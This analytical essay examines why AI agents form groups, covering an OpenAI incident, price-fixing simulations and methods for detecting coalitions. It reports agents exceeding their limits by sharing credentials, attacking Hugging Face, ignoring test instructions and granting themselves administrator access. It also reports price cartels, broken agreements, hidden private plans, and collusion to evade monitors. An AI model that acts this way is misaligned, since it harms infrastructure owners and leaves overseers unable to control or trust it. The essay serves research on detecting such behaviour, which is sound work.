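The board of 8 July followed an earlier one in the same package service. On 12 May, an agent in training needed a missing file and left a note there asking others to upload it. Other agents found such notes the next day and began to answer with their own. By the end of June, agents were using the service to share commands and credentials, and on 4 July their activity overloaded it. OpenAI brought a rebuilt version online on 6 July, erasing the old messages.

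The tests resumed the next day, and the earliest transcript begins at about 21:00. Agents had started a new exchange 19 hours later, by 16:01 on 8 July. PHASEONE10841 set up the main board about seven hours after that, without knowing the first one existed.

When OpenAI put similar agents back into a similar environment, they formed a group again within a day. This was not a group defending itself against an attempt to break it up. The agents that started the new boards had no messages from the old one, and PHASEONE10841 was seeking help with its task, not trying to restore a group. OpenAI hadn't aimed the rebuild at the group either. A responder had linked the activity to an improvised message board on 27 June, but the managers in charge of the response didn't recognise its importance.

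The separate starts were not fully independent, though. The internal research model was in training while the earlier board was in use, so its agents may have learned to look for such channels, and erasing the messages would not remove that habit. Anderson adds that shutting down groups may favour those that are more persistent and harder to detect. That is plausible, but a single return is not enough evidence for it, especially since the new group made little effort to hide from people.

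The sudden loss of so many agents on 12 July is a better test of how the group responded to harm. Activity on the board fell, and the attack wound down. When their access to Hugging Face stopped working the next day, some agents decided to wait, and one reported to the board that a credential no longer worked. Others turned back to OpenAI's package service, and a new coordinator became important. There is no sign that the remaining agents cooperated more closely to protect themselves. But they may not have known why the others had disappeared, and fewer agents would have posted fewer messages anyway.

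The incident is also weak evidence of how often such groups would form in ordinary use. To measure what the models could do, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity and ran the models without the instructions that its products use. In later tests, restoring the products' instructions and software could reduce the models' tendency to break into infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI doesn't report a similar figure for the tendency to form groups, and agents might still cooperate through an unofficial channel without attacking anyone.

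### Why some agents gave up their own chances

In most of the models and experiments so far, agents help others when they expect something in return. Some of the agents in this incident agreed to help even though they expected to be gone before the results came in. One agent agreed to test a dangerous action and said it would report back, but never did. Its transcript ends right after the test, and the others warned everyone not to repeat it. Another promised to take part in an experiment that would probably end its chances, then tried to delay it by two hours. It gave in when a third agent pressed it to keep its word, arguing that it was already disqualified and that the result would "save hundreds".

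One possible explanation is that training on a group reward taught the model to value the group's success. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of passing, and an experiment would end its run but raise the chances of 20 other agents by 2 percentage points each. The agent would lose 0.1 expected passes and the others would gain 0.4 in total, for a net gain of 0.3. Training that rewards each agent for the group's total would therefore encourage the experiment. The agent might keep making such sacrifices in a test where no other agent shares its reward.

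Several facts fit this explanation. OpenAI trained the internal model to work with other agents, among other skills. Some agents helped without being asked and described their help as altruistic, noting that they would never see the results. But OpenAI has not said that it rewarded agents for a group's combined score. It describes training in which one agent hands parts of its work to subagents. A subagent that submits no answer of its own has no score to give up, so this training may have taught cooperation but not self-sacrifice.

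The agents may instead have been obeying instructions they found in their environment. Subagents do well by doing the work another agent gives them, even if they don't understand how it fits into the whole. An agent with that habit might treat an assignment on the board as part of its job. Wijk and colleagues say that agents may have taken such requests as instructions, and one OpenAI researcher suggested that training in collaboration was a possible cause. Many of the costly experiments followed requests from recruiters, and the agent that tried to delay wrote that it should "obey collective".

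Obedience can't fully explain the agents' behavior, because many took risks that nobody had assigned to them. On 9 July, after an agent called 49903 suggested a way to learn more about the scorer, a series of agents near the end of their budgets tried it on their own initiative. The agents also ignored the test's instruction to use only the assigned flaw. Any explanation based on obedience must account for why requests from strangers on a message board outweighed this more authoritative instruction.

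The third explanation is that agents weighed the benefit to the group against what they would lose themselves. Many believed they had already lost any chance of passing, so they seemed to have almost nothing to lose by running an experiment. Even slight concern for others would then be enough to justify one. Suppose an agent thinks it has a 1% chance of passing, and cares about each other agent's success one hundredth as much as its own. If an experiment would use up that chance but raise the chances of 300 other agents by one percentage point each, the agent would value the benefit as much as a 3% chance of passing itself, three times what it gives up.

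The recruiters behaved as if this were how agents decided. They approached agents with little budget left and told them that they had nothing to lose. One agent hesitated because it still had a very large budget, then agreed because its prospects were "maybe already near zero". Agent 49903, which still expected to pass, planned a risky experiment of its own but cancelled it minutes before submitting its answer because it decided that the benefit was too small to justify the danger to its task.

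These calculations were mistaken because the scorer never checked the transcripts. An agent that thought it was disqualified could still have passed by submitting the group's answer, so some volunteers may have given up a passing score.

This kind of calculation explains which agents took risks better than it explains why they cared about the others at all. An agent that valued only its own score would have no reason to run an experiment whose results it would never see, however small the downside. A few agents traded favours, each offering to run a process for the other, but an agent that expects its run to end no longer has that motive. Agents could care about each other because they were trained on group reward, or because the model picked up cooperative habits from human writing. Requests from recruiters could then persuade agents that were unsure.

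OpenAI's explanation covers the cooperation more than the sacrifice. The company trains its models to exchange information through an official tool, and it believes they extended this habit to unofficial channels. In rare cases during training, agents without the tool found notes that other agents had left in shared systems and began to work together through them. Training then reinforced the behaviour. Serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply over time in one of the training runs that contributed to the internal model.

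This timing supports OpenAI's account, but the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant during the same run. The same training rewarded some agents for cheating and for exploring systems outside their tasks. An agent could have learned to use other agents' notes only to raise its own score, without learning to cooperate as a goal in itself. OpenAI reports no comparison with a similar model without multi-agent training, which would show how much that training mattered.

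Experimenters could separate the explanations by offering agents the same risky experiment and varying one thing at a time: whether another agent asks for it, how many agents would benefit, and whether the volunteer could still pass. They could not use the model that did most of this, because OpenAI deactivated it and restricted access after the incident. GPT-5.6 Sol is still available, but it made up only about 5% of the agents involved in the attack.

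### Cooperation between separate runs

Anthropic's agents have also coordinated where their testers did not intend it. According to Anderson, the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, announced in early August 2026 that Mythos 5 had attempted a real attack during cybersecurity testing. The model had pressured the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. Instances of Mythos 5 also coordinated with agents in other test runs through public code repositories, and some used accounts that other agents had created on the code-sharing site GitHub.

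Using another agent's account is weaker evidence of a group than answering its messages, because an agent can use a working account it finds without expecting anything from the agent that made it. The coordination through repositories is closer to a coalition, but Anderson doesn't say how many agents took part or whether they changed their plans in response to one another, and he mentions no threat to them. He considers the case less serious than the one at OpenAI. He thinks that Anthropic probably trains its models to work as subagents in a similar way, but this is unconfirmed, so the case can't show whether such behaviour depends on that training.

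OpenAI's agents also left behind material that later agents used. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found secret keys that earlier agents had stored in the package service and used them to give themselves administrator access. The two sets of agents were not partners in any ordinary sense and did not need to exchange messages.

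In another case, the traces did help a group continue. After 13 July, a later set of agents rediscovered the main message board and began signing messages as the earlier agents had. The 8 July board had started without any record of the previous one, but these agents could read their predecessors' messages and adopt their existing defence.

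## Other motives that produce the same groups, and how to tell them apart

Agents may form a group during an attack for reasons unrelated to the attack. OpenAI's agents, for instance, may have cooperated because they were trained on a group reward or because they obeyed requests. Conformity, similarity, profit and efficiency can also bring agents together, and experimenters have observed each of these when nobody was threatening the agents.

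### Conformity

An agent conforms when it makes a choice because others have made it. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia measured this tendency in ten models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2026). The agents started evenly split between two meaningless options, such as the letters k and z. One at a time, they saw a list of the other agents' current choices and chose again. They had no memory of earlier rounds, no reward for agreeing and no instruction to agree, although the main prompt called the other agents "friends".

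Let m be the share of agents that support the first option minus the share that support the second. For nearly all the models, the probability that an agent chooses the first option is close to

P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(βm)],

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. De Marzo and colleagues call β the *majority force*. At β = 0, agents choose at random, and at high values they almost always follow the majority. If 30 of 50 agents support the first option, m is 0.2, and the next agent chooses that option 60% of the time when β is 1 and 77% of the time when β is 3.

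A lasting majority forms only if β is above 1, and full agreement requires a higher β. Even when all the others agree, an agent picks the opposite option with probability 1/(1 + e^(2β)), or roughly e^(−2β). If each of N agents chooses once per round, about N × e^(−2β) of them do so each round. That number falls to one when β = ½ ln N, the threshold De Marzo and colleagues derive for quick agreement. This threshold is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models, β also falls as the group grows, so agreement becomes very unlikely beyond a certain size.

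| Model | Group size at which agreement fails |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | About 30 |
| GPT-4o | About 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | About 1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Above 1,000, the largest size tested |

Two weaker models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, never reached agreement in 20 runs with 50 agents. All of these models date from 2023 and 2024, so current models may have very different limits.

In another simulation, De Marzo and colleagues started with 150 agents running on Llama 3 70B and split any group that still disagreed after ten rounds. They repeated this until the groups were small enough to agree. The agents had no rivals and gained nothing from agreeing, but someone who saw only the final groups might take them for rival alliances. The groups were coalitions only in the broad sense that each agent's choice depended on the others' choices. De Marzo told ScienceAlert that the results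 don't show that agents can already work together on complex tasks.

During an attack, conformity could spread a defence far beyond the agents that noticed the danger. If a few agents on a server block A and others copy them, most members of the resulting group may not know about the attack. The group would still be threat-driven if it would not have formed without the attack, but most of its members would have joined out of conformity.

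Conformity could also keep the group together after the attack ends. In a unanimous group of 50 agents with a majority force of 3, only about one agent strays every eight rounds, and it will probably return the next time it chooses. De Marzo told ScienceAlert that in more recent work, reversing the conditions that caused a shift in a group did not simply undo the shift. An experimenter who switches off an attack halfway through a run may therefore find the group intact and wrongly conclude that the attack played no part in forming it. The comparison runs need to have no attack from the start.

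### Similarity

Copies of one model often make the same choice without any contact. The 18 agents that named their code branch "mvp-game-loop" all ran on the same model and had started at the same time. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents wrote short stories and criticised one another's work. Several agents across separate runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although nobody had suggested a subject. Agents in different runs could not have copied the title from each other.

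Communication doesn't always make copies more varied. When Anthropic asked a swarm of agents to each build something impressive, more than half built either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. The agents could talk to one another, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

Suppose B blocks A in 60% of runs, and so does C. If their choices are independent, both will block A in 36% of runs. A higher figure might mean that they are coordinating, or only that the attacks vary in severity. For example, if half the attacks are severe and half are mild, and each agent blocks 90% of the severe ones and 30% of the mild ones, both will block A in 45% of runs without any contact. Experimenters therefore need to compare runs with the same attack, or hide C from B.

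### Profit

Agents that sell the same product can earn more by agreeing not to undercut one another. Anthropic ran a pricing game in which three to eight agents each bought at a wholesale price of 10 and tried to maximise their own profit. Suppose three sellers charge 15 and share 30 customers equally, so that each earns 50. If one seller cuts its price to 14.99 and all the customers go to the cheapest seller, it earns almost 150. The others then have to cut their prices too, and in a single round of this game, competition drives the price down to about 10, where nobody makes a profit.

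With a private channel, the agents began colluding almost immediately, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still matched prices to the penny through a public listings board. Copies of one model might have arrived at the same price independently, so matching prices alone don't prove coordination. Experimenters could test for coordination by changing one seller's price and checking whether the others follow.

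Different models can collude too. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models, runs a simulation called Vending-Bench Arena, in which each agent manages its own vending machine at the same location. In an early version, according to Futurism, Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price cartel. In a later test, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 competed for a simulated year and could email one another under pseudonyms. According to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026), all three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15, the others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

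Vending Times (2026) reports that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements in the test, Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. An agreement to cooperate is therefore poor evidence that a group exists, and experimenters should look at the prices the agents charge afterwards. A promise of defence is also poor evidence, because B may promise to help C and then do nothing when A attacks.

*Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents* describes a simulated auction in which three buyers and three sellers traded for eight rounds and could send messages. All the models tested used the messages to form cartels and enforced the minimum prices they agreed on.

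Training may affect how often models collude. Anderson reports that Anthropic traced Claude's behaviour in the Arena to training on business tasks and training to resist hostile agents. He says the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left this training out for Opus 4.8. But Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model still took part in price cartels, though less than earlier models did. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 later formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, and NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing in AI safety* gives the figure for Opus 4.8 as 4 of 12. With so few runs, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 10% of the time.

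A cartel could count as a defence if a price war counts as a threat. But that threat comes from the members themselves, so the cartel resembles the truces in Anthropic's turf war more than an alliance against A. Experimenters could test whether an outside threat also matters by adding a cheaper rival in some runs and checking whether the existing sellers collude more often.

### Efficiency

Agents may also form groups because they have different skills. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* tested this with six agents, two each on GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B. Each agent had a score between 0 and 1 for mathematics, factual knowledge and logic. Each episode covered one question and ended when no agent wanted to move to another group or after 30 rounds.

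The study covered 2,400 episodes, 400 for each of six methods of choosing groups. The groups were Nash-stable in 41.8% of episodes when agents were prompted only for their preference, 58.4% when they were prompted to reason step by step, and 73.2% when they were prompted to consider each group's skills, gaps, likely performance and coordination costs. Groups averaged 2.1 members, although nobody was threatening the agents.

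It is less clear that the agents gained from grouping. In the study's formula, a group's value is the average of its best scores in the three skills, minus a coordination penalty of 0.15 × k^1.3 for k members. The members share this value equally. By this formula, even the weakest agent gets 0.51 alone, while no agent can get more than 0.20 in a pair, and members of larger groups get even less. Every member of every group would therefore gain by leaving, and the only Nash-stable division has all six agents working alone.

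The reported stability rates can be so high because the experimenters tested stability by asking the agents whether they wanted to move, not by comparing their payoffs. An agent that wrongly believed it was better off in a group counted as stable. Mixed groups answered more accurately than groups of a single model, scoring 0.81 compared with 0.68 to 0.76, so pooling skills may have had benefits that the formula doesn't count. But the prompt asked agents to look for complementary strengths, which could have led them to form groups even where there was little to gain.

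Anthropic's search for software flaws gives a better measure of the gains from pooling. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same instructions, a shared forum and 15 open-source projects to examine, and asked them to review one another's findings. Agents running on Claude Mythos Preview found 266 flaws while generating 27 million tokens (the small units of text that models process). Separate agents, each searching an assigned part of the code, found 21 while generating 6.5 million.

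About half of the flaws the group found were outside the core code that the separate agents had to search. Within the core code, both methods needed a similar number of tokens per flaw. The group could choose where to look, so its higher total may be due more to that freedom than to cooperation. Testing separate agents with the same freedom but no forum would show how much the forum added. The two methods found only 12 flaws in common, and the separate agents found nine that the group missed.

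Anthropic created this group, but the agents decided on their own to build tools and specialise in particular kinds of flaw. Agents can also work separately because it is more efficient. When Anthropic had agents build a computer game, those running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicting changes mainly by keeping to their own files. If such agents also worked separately during an attack, they might simply have found that coordinating took more effort than it saved.

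### What each motive predicts

Suppose B and C form a group during an attack. Experimenters could rerun the situation from the beginning with one feature changed and see whether the group still forms as often. In the table, "gain" means the benefit of sharing work or fixing prices, apart from any protection against the attack. Each row assumes that the agents have only one motive.

| Reason for grouping | Threat removed | Gain removed | Members from different models | No agent gives instructions |
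|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | Weaker | Same | Same | Same |
| Conformity | Same | Same | Depends on each model's majority force | Same |
| Similarity | Same | Same | Weaker | Same |
| Profit | Same | Weaker | Same | Same |
| Efficiency | Same | Weaker | Same, or stronger if skills differ more | Same |
| Group-reward training | Weaker if members were protecting one another | Weaker if members were sharing gains | Weaker if the other models lack this training | Same |
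| Obedience to other agents | Same | Same | Depends on how each model treats requests | Weaker |

Agents seeking profit would form similar groups to agents seeking efficiency, but experimenters can separate the two motives by removing one kind of gain at a time. They can fix all prices, which still lets the agents save time by sharing work, or assign tasks that have nothing in common, which still lets the agents profit by raising prices.

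Conformity is harder to isolate, because removing the threat or the gain doesn't affect it. Experimenters could instead show B a list showing that most agents have refused to join. If B joined only to follow the majority, it should now stay out. But B might also stay out because it expects a defence with few members to fail. The test therefore works best with a defence that protects B however many others join, such as a filter it can install itself.

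Another test would hide the attack from C but let C see that other agents have blocked A. If C blocks A as often as agents that saw the attack do, the other agents' example is enough to explain its choice. Experimenters would also need runs in which C sees neither the attack nor the other agents' choices, in case C blocks A for some unrelated reason.

A test that changes the models needs the right baseline, because some models may form groups more readily than others. Suppose two copies of one model form a group in 70% of runs and two copies of another do so in 50%. If sharing a model makes no difference, a mixed pair might form a group in about 60% of runs. A rate of only 30% would suggest that similarity helps groups form. Even a rate of 60% would not completely rule out an effect of similarity, because developers may have trained both models on much of the same text.

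To test whether agents form groups out of obedience, experimenters would have to remove both the instructions in the prompt and any requests from other agents. Anthropic's game-building experiment compared prompts that told agents to form teams, assigned them to types of team, or made one agent the chief executive and told the rest to take assignments from it. The choice of prompt made little difference to the quality of the games. But every prompt told the agents to work together in some form, so the experiment doesn't show what they would have done without instructions.

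### Varying threat and gain together

When agents under attack form a group, the main explanations other than defense are often profit and efficiency, because agents that share a server usually have something to gain from each other even without an attack. An experiment can separate the effects of threat and gain by varying both.

Suppose B and C each have a task that takes ten hours. In half the runs, the first four hours of work are the same for both tasks, so one agent can do that work and share the result. In the other half, the tasks have nothing in common. In half of each kind of run, A kills B's and C's jobs. In the rest, A uses just as much processor time but leaves their jobs alone. B and C can send messages in every run, and nobody tells them to cooperate. The experimenters decide in advance what counts as a group, such as each agent changing its plan in response to the other.

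These are some invented results, as the percentage of runs in which a group forms:

| No attack, no gain | No attack, gain | Attack, no gain | Attack, gain | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 10% | 50% | Only the gain matters |
| 10% | 50% | 35% | 75% | The attack and the gain each add to grouping |
| 10% | 50% | 10% | 75% | The attack matters only when there is work to share |
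| 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | Neither matters, so conformity, similarity or habit may explain the groups |

Comparing runs with and without an attack, when there is no gain from pooling, isolates the threat's effect. If the rate of group formation rises from 10% to 35%, the attack adds 25 percentage points that shared work can't explain. The 10% rate without an attack must have some other cause.

An attack can cause grouping by making shared work more valuable. For example, if A destroys B's results, B may need C's copy to finish on time. B would then join C because of the attack, but not to protect itself from A. An experiment couldn't distinguish this effect from an attack that causes grouping by itself if every run included both an attack and a gain from shared work, because either could produce groups in, say, 75% of runs.

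About 40 runs of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 35% at the 5% significance level. Showing that the attack has a larger effect when there is work to share would take nearly 80 runs in each of the four conditions, if the attack adds 25 percentage points with shared work and nothing without it. Adding agents to each run is not a substitute for more runs, because 30 copies that respond to the same attack in the same way are not 30 independent observations.

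The attack in this design also interrupts B's and C's work, which could lead them to talk for reasons other than defence. In a further set of runs, experimenters could interrupt their jobs equally often through random faults, with no attacker. If groups became just as common as under attack, interruption would explain the rise. In another set, experimenters could warn B and C about an attack that never comes, to create a threat without damage. Finally, experimenters could block the channel between B and C in some of the runs under attack and compare the losses. If B and C lost as many jobs with the channel as without it, their group did not protect them.

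### What agents write about their motives

Experiments of this kind aren't possible once a group has formed in ordinary use. An investigator would have to rely on what the agents wrote and did, and public messages can be misleading. According to NeuronFeed, Fable 5 refused one invitation to join a cartel while privately planning to match its competitors' prices. Sol's emails in the Arena would mislead in the opposite direction, because Sol proposed a cartel and then undercut the others' prices as soon as they agreed.

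The reasoning a model writes before it acts can be more revealing. It showed Fable 5's plan, and TechRepublic reports that in one run Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund requests would save money because there was no clear penalty. But the reasoning can also omit a motive. Copies that independently make the same choice have no reason to mention one another, and an agent that follows the majority may give a different reason for its choice.

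Developers could make agents' written reasoning less informative by penalising what they find in it during training. Anderson argues that if bad behaviour still earns a high reward, adding another language model to watch for it pushes agents to misbehave more subtly, or even to collude in hiding it. An agent might then stop writing about an alliance but stay in it.

Stated reasons are still useful as hypotheses, which experimenters can test by recreating the situation without the attack.

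### Looking for coalitions inside the models

*Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI*, by Berg, Schneider and Bailey, proposes looking for coalitions in agents' hidden states, the numbers a neural network computes between its input and its output. The method measures the *mutual information* between each pair of agents, which is how much knowing one agent's hidden state reduces uncertainty about the other's. If two agents each have two equally likely states, their mutual information is one bit when the states always match and zero when they are independent.

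The method treats these measurements as the strengths of links in a network and looks for the division into two parts that cuts the weakest links without just splitting off one poorly connected agent. It can then divide each part again. The ratio R compares the average mutual information within the parts to the average between them. A value near 1 means there is no clear division.

In the experiment with twelve agents in three groups, the first division kept every group whole in four of five runs. After Berg and colleagues swapped two agents between groups, rewards dipped briefly, then recovered and no longer showed any sign of the swap. The method still identified the new membership in all five runs.

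In a control experiment, Berg and colleagues tested whether the hidden-state method could distinguish coalitions from agents that merely behave alike. They trained twelve agents separately, with no contact, to imitate one of three fixed rules. Agents with the same rule agreed 98.4% of the time, and two standard methods that sort agents by behaviour found three groups. The hidden-state method found no clear division when each agent received its own random input (R = 1.01), but when all the agents received the same input, it also found groups that did not exist.

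Agents on a server under attack receive much of the same input, such as failed jobs and error messages, so the hidden states of B and C could be related even if neither knew about the other. To rule out this explanation, investigators would have to replay the situation with different inputs for each agent, which they could not do during a live attack.

The same problem weakens the positive results. In the main experiment, the members of each group received a signal that other groups did not, and agents that switched groups began to receive their new group's signal. The method may therefore have detected the shared signals rather than anything the agents had learned about their partners. Running it on untrained agents that receive the same signals would test this. If it found the same groups, training could not explain them.

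In their language model test, Berg and colleagues used one small model, Qwen3-0.6B, rather than separate agents. They gave it descriptions of four people and treated the hidden states at their names as if they belonged to four agents. The method recovered the teams described in the text in all five sets of prompts. When the text said that Alice and Bob were a team but described Alice working closely with Carol, the method grouped people by the team labels. With the labels removed, it found the pair that worked together instead.

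The test shows that a model can represent teams it reads about, but not that the method can find a coalition among several agents. The labels also suggest that if B and C belong to different official teams but secretly work together, references to those teams in their instructions might hide the coalition from the method.

Even if the method works on real groups, it requires access to every agent's hidden states, which outside investigators usually don't have for commercial models. It also identifies which agents are connected, but not why. Berg and colleagues recommend using it to find groups that deserve closer examination, not to detect collusion or intent.
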